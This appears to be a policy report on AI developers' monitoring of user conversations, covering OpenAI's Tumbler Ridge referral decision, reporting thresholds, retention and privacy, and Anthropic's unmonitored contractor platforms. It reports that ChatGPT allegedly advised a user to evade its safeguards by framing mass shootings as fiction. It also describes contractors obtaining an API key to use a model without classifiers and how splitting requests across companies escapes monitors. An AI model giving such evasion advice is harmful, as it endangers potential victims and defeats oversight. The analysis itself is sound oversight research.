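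The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026) adds details that OpenAI's letter leaves out. According to people familiar with the matter, Van Rootselaar had, over several days, described scenarios involving gun violence. About a dozen employees debated what to do. Some thought the messages pointed to possible real violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the Canadian police, but the leaders decided against it. OpenAI confirmed to the newspaper that it had considered a referral.

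In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologized to the town in a letter to a local newspaper, saying he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the authorities (Fortune, 2026).

### Who made the decision

In their lawsuits, the victims and their families allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat against real people and recommended contacting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP). They also allege that the global affairs team, which handles public relations and policy, overruled the investigators (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). In one complaint, the plaintiffs allege "on information and belief" that the team's head, Chris Lehane, or someone under him made the decision and that Altman ratified it. This legal phrase means that they believe the claim but can't yet prove it from direct knowledge.

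Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had taken part in the decision. He said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and denied that political or public-relations concerns affect these cases. In the statement Bond quotes, Kwon doesn't say who made the final decision or deny that some investigators wanted to call the police.

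On the first account, the automated monitoring worked. It found the conversations, and people read them eight months before the attack, so a classifier with better recall would not have changed the outcome. The dispute is about a human judgment made under the company's own rule, after employees who had seen the evidence disagreed about what it meant.

The software did fail with the second account, and OpenAI's own defense suggests how much it may have missed. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), a blog post that draws on TechCrunch's reporting, the company told the court that ChatGPT had refused over 1,800 of Van Rootselaar's prompts and had urged her more than 500 times to seek professional help. The company also said that she complained about ChatGPT's updates in the fall of 2025 and that her use then fell by more than 90 percent.

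OpenAI offers these numbers as evidence that ChatGPT behaved responsibly. The published figures don't separate her two accounts, but she must have been using the second by the fall of 2025, because OpenAI had already banned the first. If even a few hundred of the refusals came from the second account, OpenAI had a long record of refused requests on an account it says it didn't know about until after the shooting. A simple count of those refusals would have given someone a good reason to look at the account.

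The plaintiffs also object to what ChatGPT wrote when it didn't refuse. The Canadian Press cites reports in the magazine *Mother Jones* that the chatbot advised Van Rootselaar to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shootings as fictional or hypothetical. OpenAI accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. If the reports are right, ChatGPT's advice made the reviewers' work harder, because many people write violent fiction and a reviewer would have less reason to suspect a real plan behind a scene labeled as fiction.

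### The old threshold and the new one

In 2025, OpenAI required a credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others before it would contact the police. A user who described shootings for days without naming a school or a date could lose their account for breaking the rules without meeting that standard.

OpenAI later loosened the criteria with help from experts in mental health, behavior and law enforcement. O'Leary wrote that the criteria now allow for a user who may be about to commit an attack despite never discussing its target, means and timing in ChatGPT. They still include the words "imminent and credible", but reviewers can now infer more from incomplete evidence.

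In April 2026, OpenAI said that when staff assess a flag and find signs of serious real-world harm, they escalate the case to a more in-depth investigation, which uses structured criteria to rate the overall risk. Only a limited subset of cases gets this far. Mental health and behavioral experts help with the difficult ones, and the company notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others. OpenAI hasn't published the criteria, so outsiders can't use them to predict how it would rate a given case.

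These are the company's own commitments. OpenAI's (2025) policy on police requests allows the company to disclose user data in limited emergency circumstances but does not require it to make a referral.

O'Leary also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered the account today. This is weak evidence about the new criteria, because everyone judging that account already knows what its owner later did. Reviewers won't have that knowledge when they judge the next ambiguous account.

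The timing of the change may matter more. In the letter, written 16 days after the shooting, O'Leary dates the work with the experts to "several months ago", so OpenAI had probably begun to loosen its criteria before the attack. If it had then reviewed the accounts it had already banned for violence, it might have referred this one to the police in time. O'Leary doesn't mention such a review. A company can rerun its classifiers on stored conversations overnight when it changes their rules, but somebody has to reopen a case to change a decision that a person made under the old rules.

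### Threats to oneself

OpenAI treats the risk of suicide differently. TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’* quotes an earlier statement in which the company said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because ChatGPT conversations are uniquely private. ChatGPT instead offers crisis resources and encourages the user to contact a professional or someone they trust. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's, and both the software and trained reviewers detect signs of acute distress, OpenAI may notify the parent without showing them the conversation. In April 2026, OpenAI was planning a similar feature for adults, who could choose a trusted contact in advance.

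There is a reasonable case for treating threats to others differently from suicide risk. A person threatened by somebody else has not chosen the risk, and a police visit can make a suicidal person's crisis worse. But the same person can be a danger to themselves and to others. Local police had visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental-health concerns, and she killed herself at the end of the attack. A reviewer who sees mainly despair in such a person's conversation may choose the response that doesn't involve the police.

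*AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (Lior, 2026) describes a lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, who killed himself in October 2025 after long conversations with Google's Gemini. His father claims that Google flagged the account 38 times in five weeks for sensitive content but never restricted it. If that is true, the failure came at an earlier stage than in the OpenAI case, where the flag led to a review and a ban.

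### What a lower threshold would cost

Before the shooting, OpenAI usually made 15 to 30 referrals to the police a year, according to Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*, a short summary of reporting by the Journal. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February 2026, so this was at most one referral a year for every 30 million of them. The same summary says some employees wanted to alert the police more often, while the legal team argued for users' privacy. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published its own count or said how far the number rose under the looser criteria.

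OpenAI sends far more reports about child abuse than about threats of violence. A picture that matches a known abuse image is already evidence of a crime, whereas a reviewer deciding whether to report a threat has to predict what the user will do, and most people who write about violence never attack anyone.

A hypothetical example can show how large the downside of a lower threshold might be. Suppose OpenAI's systems flag 100,000 accounts a year for violent content, ten of those users are planning an attack, and reviewers give each account a risk score. Assume that attackers' and harmless users' scores follow bell curves of the same width, and that the attackers' average is two standard deviations higher. If one attacker and one harmless user were picked at random, the attacker would have the higher score 92 percent of the time, which is probably better than reviewers could do from text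 alone.

| Threshold (standard deviations above the harmless average) | Attackers reported, out of 10 | Harmless people reported | Harmless people per attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.6 | 135 | 85 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 2,275 | 455 |
| 1 | 8.4 | 15,864 | about 1,890 |

Lowering the threshold from 3 to 2 catches 3.4 more attackers on average and reports about 2,100 more harmless people. Lowering it from 2 to 1 also catches 3.4 more attackers, but reports about 13,600 more harmless people. Someone could therefore reasonably support OpenAI's first loosening of the criteria and oppose a second.

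Whether reporting 455 harmless people per attacker is too many depends largely on what the police do with a report. If an officer checks a name against existing records and makes a phone call, the harm seems small compared with the chance to stop a mass shooting. If armed officers go to the homes of 455 novelists and unhappy teenagers, some of those visits could end badly. People who hear about the visits may also stop confiding violent thoughts to ChatGPT, including people it might have persuaded to get help.

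The police can often judge a report better than the company can, because they have information the company lacks. In this case, they knew about the earlier visits and had temporarily removed guns from the home, while OpenAI's reviewers had only the conversations. Together, these facts would have been more alarming than either set alone, which is a good argument for a somewhat lower threshold for referral. Still, the police already had serious reasons for concern, and nobody can know whether a report in June 2025 would have led them to act differently over the next eight months or prevented the attack.

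### The duty to warn

The plaintiffs borrow their legal argument from a California case about a psychotherapist. As Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, recounts it, a patient named Prosenjit Poddar told a therapist in 1969 that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The therapist notified the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her. In 1976, the California Supreme Court ruled that a therapist with good reason to believe that a patient seriously endangers an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. Most American states now recognize some version of this duty.

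In the Tarasoff case, the therapist told the police, but that wasn't enough. The case established a duty to protect the victim, which a company could breach even after filing a police report.

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argued in an October court filing that OpenAI had a similar duty because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI responded that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law, McIntyre (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*. That argument may well succeed in court, but it doesn't settle what the law should be. Altman has asked for therapist-like privacy for ChatGPT conversations, as Futurism noted in its coverage of public anger at OpenAI's scanning of chats. Anyone who asks for that privacy has to explain why the chatbot's developer shouldn't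 also have a therapist's duty to protect.

One possible explanation is that therapists train for years, have a few dozen patients and can ask them follow-up questions face to face, while OpenAI's reviewers read text from strangers. Lior also points out that violent talk in a chat often has no identifiable target, whereas Poddar had named Tarasoff. But she thinks a duty to warn would be easier to impose on AI companies in one respect, because American law holds them to much weaker confidentiality rules than therapists.

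Lior worries most that companies might monitor less to avoid learning anything that would create a duty. OpenAI's legal position in two shootings shows why this is plausible. In a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about Tumbler Ridge, because OpenAI's own system flagged the account and its staff discussed calling the police. If the company had not monitored use of its model, the plaintiffs would have much less evidence.

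### The lawsuits in early December 2026

The families of seven victims sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and 30 people who had been at the school sued on September 2. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (The Canadian Press, 2026, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*). The province announced its own suit on September 21 (Mall, 2026, *B.C. is filing lawsuit against OpenAI in California*). By mid-November, McIntyre counted 41 suits, including one from the local school district.

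OpenAI first asked the court to dismiss the cases in September, and has argued that British Columbia would be a better place to hear them. The victims and families replied that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that the province's wrongful-death rules could leave some of them with very little compensation. On November 18, OpenAI filed another motion to dismiss, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had not ruled on that motion by early December.

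Corley ruled on December 3 that most of the chat excerpts in the court papers must become public. OpenAI had cited the RCMP's investigation, Canadian privacy law and an American law on stored communications as reasons to keep them sealed. Corley noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and allowed only narrow redactions, for example of instructions for making weapons. The complete logs remain sealed while the parties negotiate, Bot Mutiny reports. If the logs are released, outsiders will be able to read much of what OpenAI's reviewers read in June 2025 and judge the decision for themselves, which almost never happens with a flagged account.

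### Transparency or a legal requirement to report

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, opposes forcing AI companies to report more users to the police. He argues that such a law would encourage companies to watch their users more closely and could expose harmless people to investigation. He also doubts that the rule would stop at chatbots, because technology companies carry nearly everything people write, including emails and stored documents, and a similar standard could cover almost all of it.

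Geist accepts that, in hindsight, reporting Van Rootselaar would have been better than only banning her. But he would judge OpenAI by its process and whether the company followed it. He wants the law to make companies disclose their standards for escalating a case and publish yearly totals of what they report to the authorities. If a standard proved too strict, the government could develop a uniform one.

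The strongest evidence for Geist's view is that Canada's AI minister had to summon OpenAI's executives to a meeting to learn how their policy worked. If OpenAI had published its threshold, critics could have objected to it before anyone died. But a yearly total of referrals is little help in judging OpenAI's decisions. A total of 30 could mean that OpenAI reported every dangerous person it found, or only a tenth of them. It would be more useful to know how often reviewers recommended a referral and their superiors refused, and how many referrals the police found justified.

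Others want the government to set the rule. Eby has called for national standards on when AI companies must contact the police. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024 and now co-directs the nonprofit Maiden Labs, told Bond that only those who profit from the companies' safety systems examine them. Marple sees Tumbler Ridge as showing the risks of letting companies regulate themselves instead of requiring them to report violent threats. A legal standard would at least take the choice of threshold away from a company that has to worry about both its reputation and its users' trust. Someone would still have to judge whether a particular conversation met the standard. And if the law punished only missed threats, companies would have good reason to report far too many people.

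Lior proposes a narrower duty to warn, which would apply only after an AI system had flagged a user and people had reviewed the case. It would begin with the most serious and credible threats. The duty would probably have covered the June 2025 account, if a court had agreed that the threat was credible, but not the second account, which no one at OpenAI had reviewed. A company could also avoid the duty by letting software close accounts without human review, so the law would have to require that review too.

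## Privacy limits and the traffic that is not monitored

A developer can report a threat only if a person or an automated system has read the conversation that contains it. When OpenAI or Anthropic reviews a conversation, a model nearly always reads it first, and people disagree about whether this invades the user's privacy.

### Whether reading by a machine invades privacy

People who worry about someone reading their private messages usually worry about what the reader will do. A human reader may think less of them, gossip, or remember the contents for years. A classifier only produces a score, and for most conversations nothing else happens. Without automated review, a developer looking for misuse would have to show its staff many innocent conversations.

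Automated review can spare most users from having their messages read by a person. A staff of 15,000 could read about one in every 320 ChatGPT interactions, by the estimate in section 2. At that rate, someone who sends 1,000 messages a year would have about three of them read by a stranger, and only a 4 percent chance of having none read. If software read everything and passed one message in 100,000 to a person, about 1 percent of such users would have a message read by a person in a year.

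The same numbers also support the view that automated review is worse for privacy. Human reviewers alone would leave 997 of the 1,000 messages unread, whereas software examines all 1,000. The cost of labor used to limit what a company could find out about its users, whatever the company's intentions. Automated review also lets a company search every conversation for a new subject almost at once, by adding it to the monitor's instructions. With 15,000 human reviewers, the company would have to explain the change to all of them, and some might object or tell a journalist.

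Suppose a shopkeeper asks a chatbot about his debts for several weeks, and a model summarizes the conversations. If the company deletes the summary before anyone opens it, he has lost very little, because nobody new has learned about the debts. But until then, an employee could misuse the summary or a hacker could steal it, and a one-page summary is much quicker to search than weeks of chat. Clio's research runs reduce this risk by leaving out names and hiding small groups.

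A summary can also affect someone even if no human reads it. OpenAI's safety summaries, for example, can make ChatGPT more cautious with a user, who may never learn why.

Suppose a nurse treating an overdose asks how much of a common painkiller would kill an adult. Automated review has spared thousands of other users from having a person read their messages, but a classifier flags her question, and a human reviewer reads the messages around it, in which she complains about her marriage.

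The estimate of 1 percent was also based on random flagging, but classifiers flag subjects such as violence, sex and self-harm. Human reviewers are therefore most likely to read the conversations that people most want to keep private. Having people read conversations at random would spread the loss of privacy evenly. Automated review still seems better for users as a group, but it exposes a minority of them much more than the average suggests.

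In the third example, the police obtain a warrant for a suspect's chats. Whether the company still has the chats matters much more to the suspect than whether a model or an employee read them first. Users of consumer apps usually want their history saved, so the police could obtain many chats even from a company that did no monitoring. Monitoring adds flags and scores to that record and gives the company a reason to keep some of the text longer.

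In all three examples, the harm depends more on how long the company stores the text, who can open it and what happens after a flag than on whether a machine or a person reads it first. A company can promise to store text briefly and let few people read it, but users have to trust it to keep that promise, and automated review gives it far more to abuse if it doesn't.

### The reaction in August 2025

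In August 2025, many ChatGPT users apparently learned for the first time how OpenAI monitors them. In a statement about helping people in distress, the company explained that it scans conversations, sends human reviewers those that suggest a plan to hurt others, and may call the police. Futurism reported an angry reaction.

Gizmodo notes that OpenAI's privacy policy already allowed it to use prompts to prevent misuse, and that the company had said it used both automated systems and human reviewers. But few people read privacy policies, and those who do would not learn from a general statement about preventing misuse that their prompts could lead to a call to the police.

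Angry posts are poor evidence of what most users think, because people who don't mind being monitored have little reason to write about it. After the Tumbler Ridge shooting six months later, OpenAI faced the opposite complaint, that it had read a user's messages and not called the police. The two complaints are compatible, since someone might want the company to report a credible threat and still resent finding out from a blog post that strangers may read their chats.

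In the threat report that Gizmodo covered, OpenAI tried to reassure ordinary users by saying that it looks for patterns of behavior "rather than isolated model interactions". This probably reduces false accusations, but finding a pattern requires more of a user's history than judging one message, so users also lose some privacy.

### How long developers keep conversations and who may read them

Developers usually keep business customers' text for no more than 30 days, with exceptions for flagged text. OpenAI may keep its API logs longer if the law requires it, or if this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic keeps text from its most capable models, which it calls Covered Models, for at least 30 days.

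Anthropic describes its exception in two ways. According to one help page, the company can keep text after 30 days if its automated systems have flagged it. *Covered Models* refers instead to text that is "subject to a safety investigation". The difference matters because most flags for rare harms are wrong. If a flag is enough, much of the text that Anthropic keeps for longer will be harmless, far more than if someone has to open an investigation first.

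OpenAI has several arrangements for customers who want more privacy. Some of them use Private Safety Processing, which OpenAI previewed in August 2026 in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models*. The system automatically looks for patterns across a customer's stored conversations without showing the text to OpenAI's staff.

| Arrangement for business customers | Where the text is stored | Whether the developer's staff may read it |
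|---|---|---|
| OpenAI API, default | OpenAI's logs, usually for up to 30 days | Yes, if flagged |
| OpenAI, zero data retention | Nowhere after processing | No |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | Storage that the customer controls | No, unless the customer shares it |
| OpenAI, Private Retention | Encrypted logs on systems that OpenAI manages | No, unless the law requires it |
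| OpenAI, Safety Retention | OpenAI keeps text that its classifiers flag | Yes |
| Anthropic, Covered Models by default | Anthropic or the cloud reseller, for at least 30 days | At Anthropic, approved reviewers only, for example after a flag |

The exception for suspected child sexual abuse images, described in section 1, applies to all of OpenAI's arrangements because American law requires the company to report such material.

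OpenAI can also move a customer to a less private arrangement. With written notice, it may withdraw zero data retention for particular models and put the customer on Private Retention. It may instead use Safety Retention, which lets its staff read flagged text, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks.

These options are for businesses. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) notes that OpenAI's zero-retention controls don't apply to the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Anthropic also stores consumers' conversations and can keep flagged chats for up to two years. So a bank can get stronger privacy protection for its business plans than a person can for a conversation about suicide. Individuals lack the lawyers and large budgets that businesses can bargain with, so they can only accept the terms or stop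 using the service.

### Government requests for user data

Governments have asked OpenAI for data far more often as ChatGPT has grown. The company separates requests for account details, such as a name or payment information, from requests for content, such as prompts and answers. Police can also make an emergency request if someone is in danger of death or serious injury.

| Period | Requests for account details | Requests for content | Emergency requests |
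|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| July–December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| January–June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |

Requests for content rose elevenfold in a year and a half, to 146 in early 2026, which is still very few for a service with around a billion users. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI disclosed content in response to 62 of 75 requests, affecting 84 accounts. If it complied at the same rate in early 2026, it disclosed content about 120 times. It was much stricter about emergency requests, disclosing data for only one of the ten it received in late 2025.

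The table leaves out American national-security requests, which companies may report only in broad ranges. OpenAI reported a range of 0 to 249 for the second half of 2025.

Anthropic reported no government requests of any kind for the first half of 2025. Where possible, it asks agencies to request business customers' data from the customers themselves, which may partly explain why it reported none. Like OpenAI, Anthropic discloses data only in response to valid legal process or in an emergency. It also tells users about requests for their data, with some exceptions.

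An agency can also ask a company to preserve an account's data while the agency seeks a warrant. Anthropic explains that such a request can cover 90 days under American law. A chat that the company would normally have deleted after 30 days may therefore still exist when the warrant arrives.

Companies give the authorities much more information as a result of their own monitoring than in response to government requests. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI received 794 government requests of the three kinds in the table, and sent about 160 times as many reports of suspected child abuse to the American clearinghouse. Few people would object to the purpose of these reports, but the count of government requests leaves out nearly all of OpenAI's disclosures.

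The American Civil Liberties Union and others told a US court in June 2026 that privacy laws "lag decades behind the technology", according to MLex's *ACLU, others support Anthropic's US challenge to security risk label* (2026). They were writing about government surveillance in general, including the bulk purchase of commercial data, not about how AI developers monitor their users. But if they are right, a user is safer with a company that has deleted a conversation than with one that promises to resist a demand for it.

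### Customers with zero data retention

AI developers still monitor traffic under a zero-retention contract, but they can't compare today's request with last week's. OpenAI checks each interaction separately, and Anthropic runs its real-time classifiers.

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters an example of an attack this can hide. A user might ask about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in another ask about remote access or what security tools can detect.

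OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for making sure their own users follow its policies. A hospital can probably supervise its doctors, but a small firm that passes on requests from thousands of strangers may have neither the staff nor much desire to check them. A thief who stole such a customer's API key would also benefit from the lack of stored requests.

For these reasons, Anthropic began in June 2026 to require 30 days of data storage for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, even for customers who had zero data retention for older models. It knew many customers would dislike this. In its August risk report, which Axios quotes, the company wrote that the rule could "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't do the same.

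Five days after the risk report appeared, OpenAI took a different approach by previewing Private Safety Processing, which is meant to detect such patterns without giving up zero data retention. If the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives only its category and severity. The customer receives the full alert, can investigate it using its own records, and may send OpenAI some of the text if it wants to appeal.

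Anthropic soon moved in the same direction. In early September it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which stores the data in cloud systems that the customer controls. Until the new system is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with no data retention. This temporary exception covers customers' own internal business applications and certain products built on Claude. It doesn't cover the Mythos models, which lack some of Fable's safeguards against misuse in biology and hacking. Anthropic's rules still made 30-day retention the default after the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. The headline of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* therefore overstates the change.

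Anthropic narrowed the exemption from storage for its newest models, but within three months it partly restored the exemption for selected customers. Businesses that keep using older Claude models can keep their old terms.

Both companies' new systems should work well when a customer is the victim of a thief or a dishonest employee. The customer's security staff know the business, so they can tell an attack from a planned test much better than OpenAI, which sees only a category and a severity score. The systems are weaker when the customer is responsible for the misuse. A front company for a scam would receive the alerts, hold the evidence and have no reason to share it. OpenAI could close the account because of the alerts, but its staff would not have read anything the customer wrote, so stronger privacy gives them less chance to correct the software's mistakes.

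### Resellers, private machines and rival companies

When customers use Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the cloud company holds the stored text. On Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service, Anthropic holds it. An attacker who used all three services would leave part of the evidence with each company, and none of them would see the whole attack unless they combined their records.

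Developers cannot monitor downloadable models that people run on their own machines. Anyone with suitable hardware can run a model such as Llama-3-70B, which Meta has released for download, without an account that Meta could watch or close. The user can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. Many people have good reasons to run models this way, such as a hospital that wants to avoid sending patient records to anyone else, but the same privacy also protects people who use models for extortion.

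When traffic is not monitored, investigators have to start from the harm, as Google's Mandiant staff do. A ban from a commercial service may also change little, as with the surveillance system in Mali.

Strict monitoring may also drive some users to downloadable models. How much this matters depends on how capable those models are. A banned user loses only some time and convenience if a downloadable model can do the same harmful task. If none can, monitoring the stronger commercial models can still prevent the harm. The case for close monitoring is therefore strongest for models that can do something dangerous that no downloadable model can.

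Misuse split between companies is hard to detect for a similar reason. Suppose an attack needs six components and each company's monitor flags any user who requests four of them. Someone who gets two components from each of three companies will never trigger a flag, even if every monitor works perfectly. Lowering the threshold to two would catch this person, along with many innocent users who needed two of the components for ordinary work.

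Companies can share what they know, as OpenAI did when it told Anthropic about the operation in Kenya. But such tips usually follow an investigation, and in this example none of the three companies has a reason to start one. They could find the pattern by pooling all their users' conversations, but that would invade privacy far more than anything they do now. Sharing only the email addresses or payment details of banned users would be much less intrusive, but it would help only after one company had caught someone.

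### The contractor conversations that Anthropic did not monitor

Anthropic also failed for eleven months to monitor traffic on platforms it used for its own work. It disclosed the failure in its August 2026 risk report, which The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) describes in detail. The users were contractors, whose conversations with Claude and ratings of its answers help the company improve its models. Most of them could have open-ended conversations with the models, as customers can.

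In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but those classifiers did not run on the contractors' platforms until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the platforms, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic admitted that many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of weapon-maker that its safeguards are meant to stop.

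The cause was a setting meant for internal use. It turned off both blocking and the logging of flags, so reviewers received nothing. An ordinary classifier fault might have shown up as an unusual rise or fall in the number of flags. With no flags logged, the platform looked like one where nobody asks for anything dangerous.

Anthropic had kept the conversations, so it could still search them. Reading 133 million exchanges at 30 seconds each would take people about 1.1 million hours, so the company had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the contractors had typed. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

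| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | How many staff read |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same systems | 757 | Not stated |
| Exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to get harmful answers | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everything else | 62 | 62 |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the transcripts they read, although a few contained information that could be used for good or harm. Anthropic concluded that the failure was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

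The audit is good evidence about the 62 transcripts, because people read all of them, but weaker evidence about the 378 from the exercises. People read a random 30 of those and found no misuse, which at 95 percent confidence is compatible with misuse in as many as 35 of the 378. This group also deserved the most suspicion. The Next Web reports a footnote in which Anthropic admits that a would-be attacker could probably have got a job in this kind of role with one of its vendors. That person's requests would have looked like part of the work. Reading the other 348 transcripts at ten minutes each would have taken 58 hours.

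The audit also can't show how many dangerous conversations Sonnet 5 missed, because staff read only what it flagged. Anthropic could estimate this from the exercises, where it knows contractors were trying to get harmful answers, by counting how many of the successful attempts the model flagged.

The blogger thezvi (2026) argues in *Anthropic Risk Report* that short conversations may also be dangerous, because someone making a weapon may be stuck on a single problem that one good answer could solve. He agrees with Anthropic that long conversations are more dangerous. He also thinks the company is right to worry most that, if a gap this large could stay open for nearly a year, there may well be others that nobody has found.

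In a second incident, a few contractors on the same platforms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. One of these models was Claude Mythos Preview, which they could access for about two weeks without the biological classifiers that block harmful answers. Anthropic learned of this in April 2026 from an outside tip, not from its own monitoring, and cut off access within 90 minutes.

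The first incident strengthens Anthropic's argument for storing conversations. If the contractors' platforms had kept no text, the company would have discovered the faulty setting but could not have found out what happened while it was on. The same would be true of a similar fault affecting customers with zero data retention, unless the customers had kept records themselves. But the incident also shows that stored text gives no protection until somebody decides to search it, since the evidence was in Anthropic's own systems for up to eleven months.

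*Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the same document, recommends keeping the logs running even when someone turns the blocking off. It also recommends regularly sending known harmful examples through a monitor to check that it still flags them. A monthly test on the contractors' platforms would probably have revealed the fault within weeks. But someone would have had to think of testing those platforms, and Anthropic has acknowledged that its February 2026 risk report did not consider them as a source of risk.

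## What the human share of oversight consists of

While the classifiers on Anthropic's contractor platforms were off, reviewers had no flags to judge, so even better reviewers would not have discovered the problem. Somebody had to check the monitoring itself. Judging flags and checking monitors are different jobs, and a company can do one well while neglecting the other. A promise of "human oversight" is therefore too vague to test unless the company says what the people do and how much of it they do.

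### Five measures

The human share of oversight consists of reading conversations, examining flags, deciding sanctions, setting rules and thresholds, and auditing monitoring results. In the table below, "published" means the company has described the human part itself, "inferred" means the human part follows from other public information, and "unknown" means outsiders can't tell how much people do.

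| What people do | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Read conversations | Inferred: well under 1% of ChatGPT interactions | Inferred: a very small share |
| Examine flags | Unknown: staff "may review" flagged content | Unknown: approved reviewers may open flagged text |
| Decide sanctions | Published, for 2024 only: people "typically" judged the violations behind account closures | Inferred: few of the 11.4 million bans in early 2026 got an individual look |
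| Set rules and thresholds | Published: safety teams refine the policies and tools | Published: staff write the classifiers' rules and define the harm tiers |
| Audit results | Unknown: raters check samples "periodically" | Published, for 2024 tests only: 200 conversations and 5,904 cluster assignments |

People read only a small share of conversations because there are so many. Anthropic has given another reason not to raise that share, which is that the work is repetitive and some of the content can distress reviewers.

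The number of flags that people examine matters most and is the hardest to find out. Child-safety reports allow a rough estimate for one kind of flag. According to OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024, a moderator checked every picture that the company's image classifiers identified. If moderators still do this and also check matches with known images, they confirmed about 700 cases a day in the first half of 2026 and dismissed an unknown number of others. No similar estimate is possible for fraud, weapons or threats.

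OpenAI has published a clearer ratio for the coding agents its own staff use. A model reviewed tens of millions of sessions and passed about 1,000 to people, or fewer than one in 10,000. Neither company has published such a ratio for its customers' use.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of human oversight. Someone "in the loop" approves each decision, someone "on the loop" watches and steps in when something looks wrong, and someone "over the loop" sets the objectives and reviews overall results. AI developers use all three. For example, a moderator who confirms an abuse image is in the loop, while the staff who tune a classifier that refuses half a million queries are over the loop. Oversight over the loop can cover any volume of queries, but the people doing it learn late, or never, about harm to a particular user.

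### The argument that people remain in charge

One can defend automated monitoring on the grounds that people write the policies the monitors apply, check the serious cases, and can change the system when it goes wrong. If all of this is true, the software only carries out human decisions, much as a speed camera enforces a limit that lawmakers set, and it hardly matters that it does so millions of times.

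People write the policies, but terms such as "fraud" and "credible threats" have to be interpreted. A model interprets them many thousands of times a day, and its judgments determine what the policy means in practice. For example, when Anthropic's computer-use monitor flagged the attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, the model extended the policy before any person did.

Although the Tumbler Ridge case ended terribly, it supports the claim that people check serious cases, because people read the flagged conversations and decided what to do. But a monitor had flagged that account first, and nobody looked at the user's second account, which no system had flagged. People check the cases that the software ranks as serious, which may not be the most serious.

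The strongest part of the case for human oversight is that people can change the system. Anthropic has twice changed what its software did after people objected. It dropped its secret downgrades of Claude Fable 5 within a day, and it later rewrote the biology rules that had blocked too many harmless questions.

But they objected because they knew that the software was blocking or weakening answers. When a monitor blocks too little, honest users notice nothing, and the people who benefit keep quiet. That is why the contractors' classifiers could stay off for eleven months, while a fault that blocked every contractor's work would probably have lasted a few hours. People can correct the system, but they are much better at correcting false positives than false negatives.

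*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also gives two conditions for meaningful control. The first, "tracking", is that the system's behavior responds to people's reasons. The second, "tracing", is that the behavior can be traced back to a person who understood the system and could influence it. The changes to Fable 5 meet both conditions fairly well. An automated ban triggered by two customers sharing a payment card is a harder case. It can be traced to whoever wrote the rule, but that person never considered these two customers. If they are married, the system did not respond to a reason that any reviewer would have accepted.

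### The argument that their control is thin

Critics can accept that people hold the formal power and still doubt that they use it. On this view, models select what reviewers see, summaries influence how reviewers interpret it, and the volume of work makes reviewers more likely to agree with the models.

The monitor nearly always selects which accounts human reviewers see, and the effect can be large. Suppose there are 1,000 accounts that a well-informed person would ban. The monitor flags 600 of them, and the reviewers uphold 540 of those flags. Of the 460 accounts that escape a ban, the monitor missed 400 and the reviewers wrongly cleared 60. Perfect reviewers would catch only 60 more accounts, because they have no opportunity to review the 400 that the monitor didn't flag.

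People also review some cases that no monitor picked out as suspicious. OpenAI's report for 2024 mentions investigators who search particular services for particular harms, such as scams, without waiting for a flag. Other cases come from appeals, outside tips and random samples. Frequent use of these routes would weaken the critics' argument considerably, but neither company has published how many cases arrive this way.

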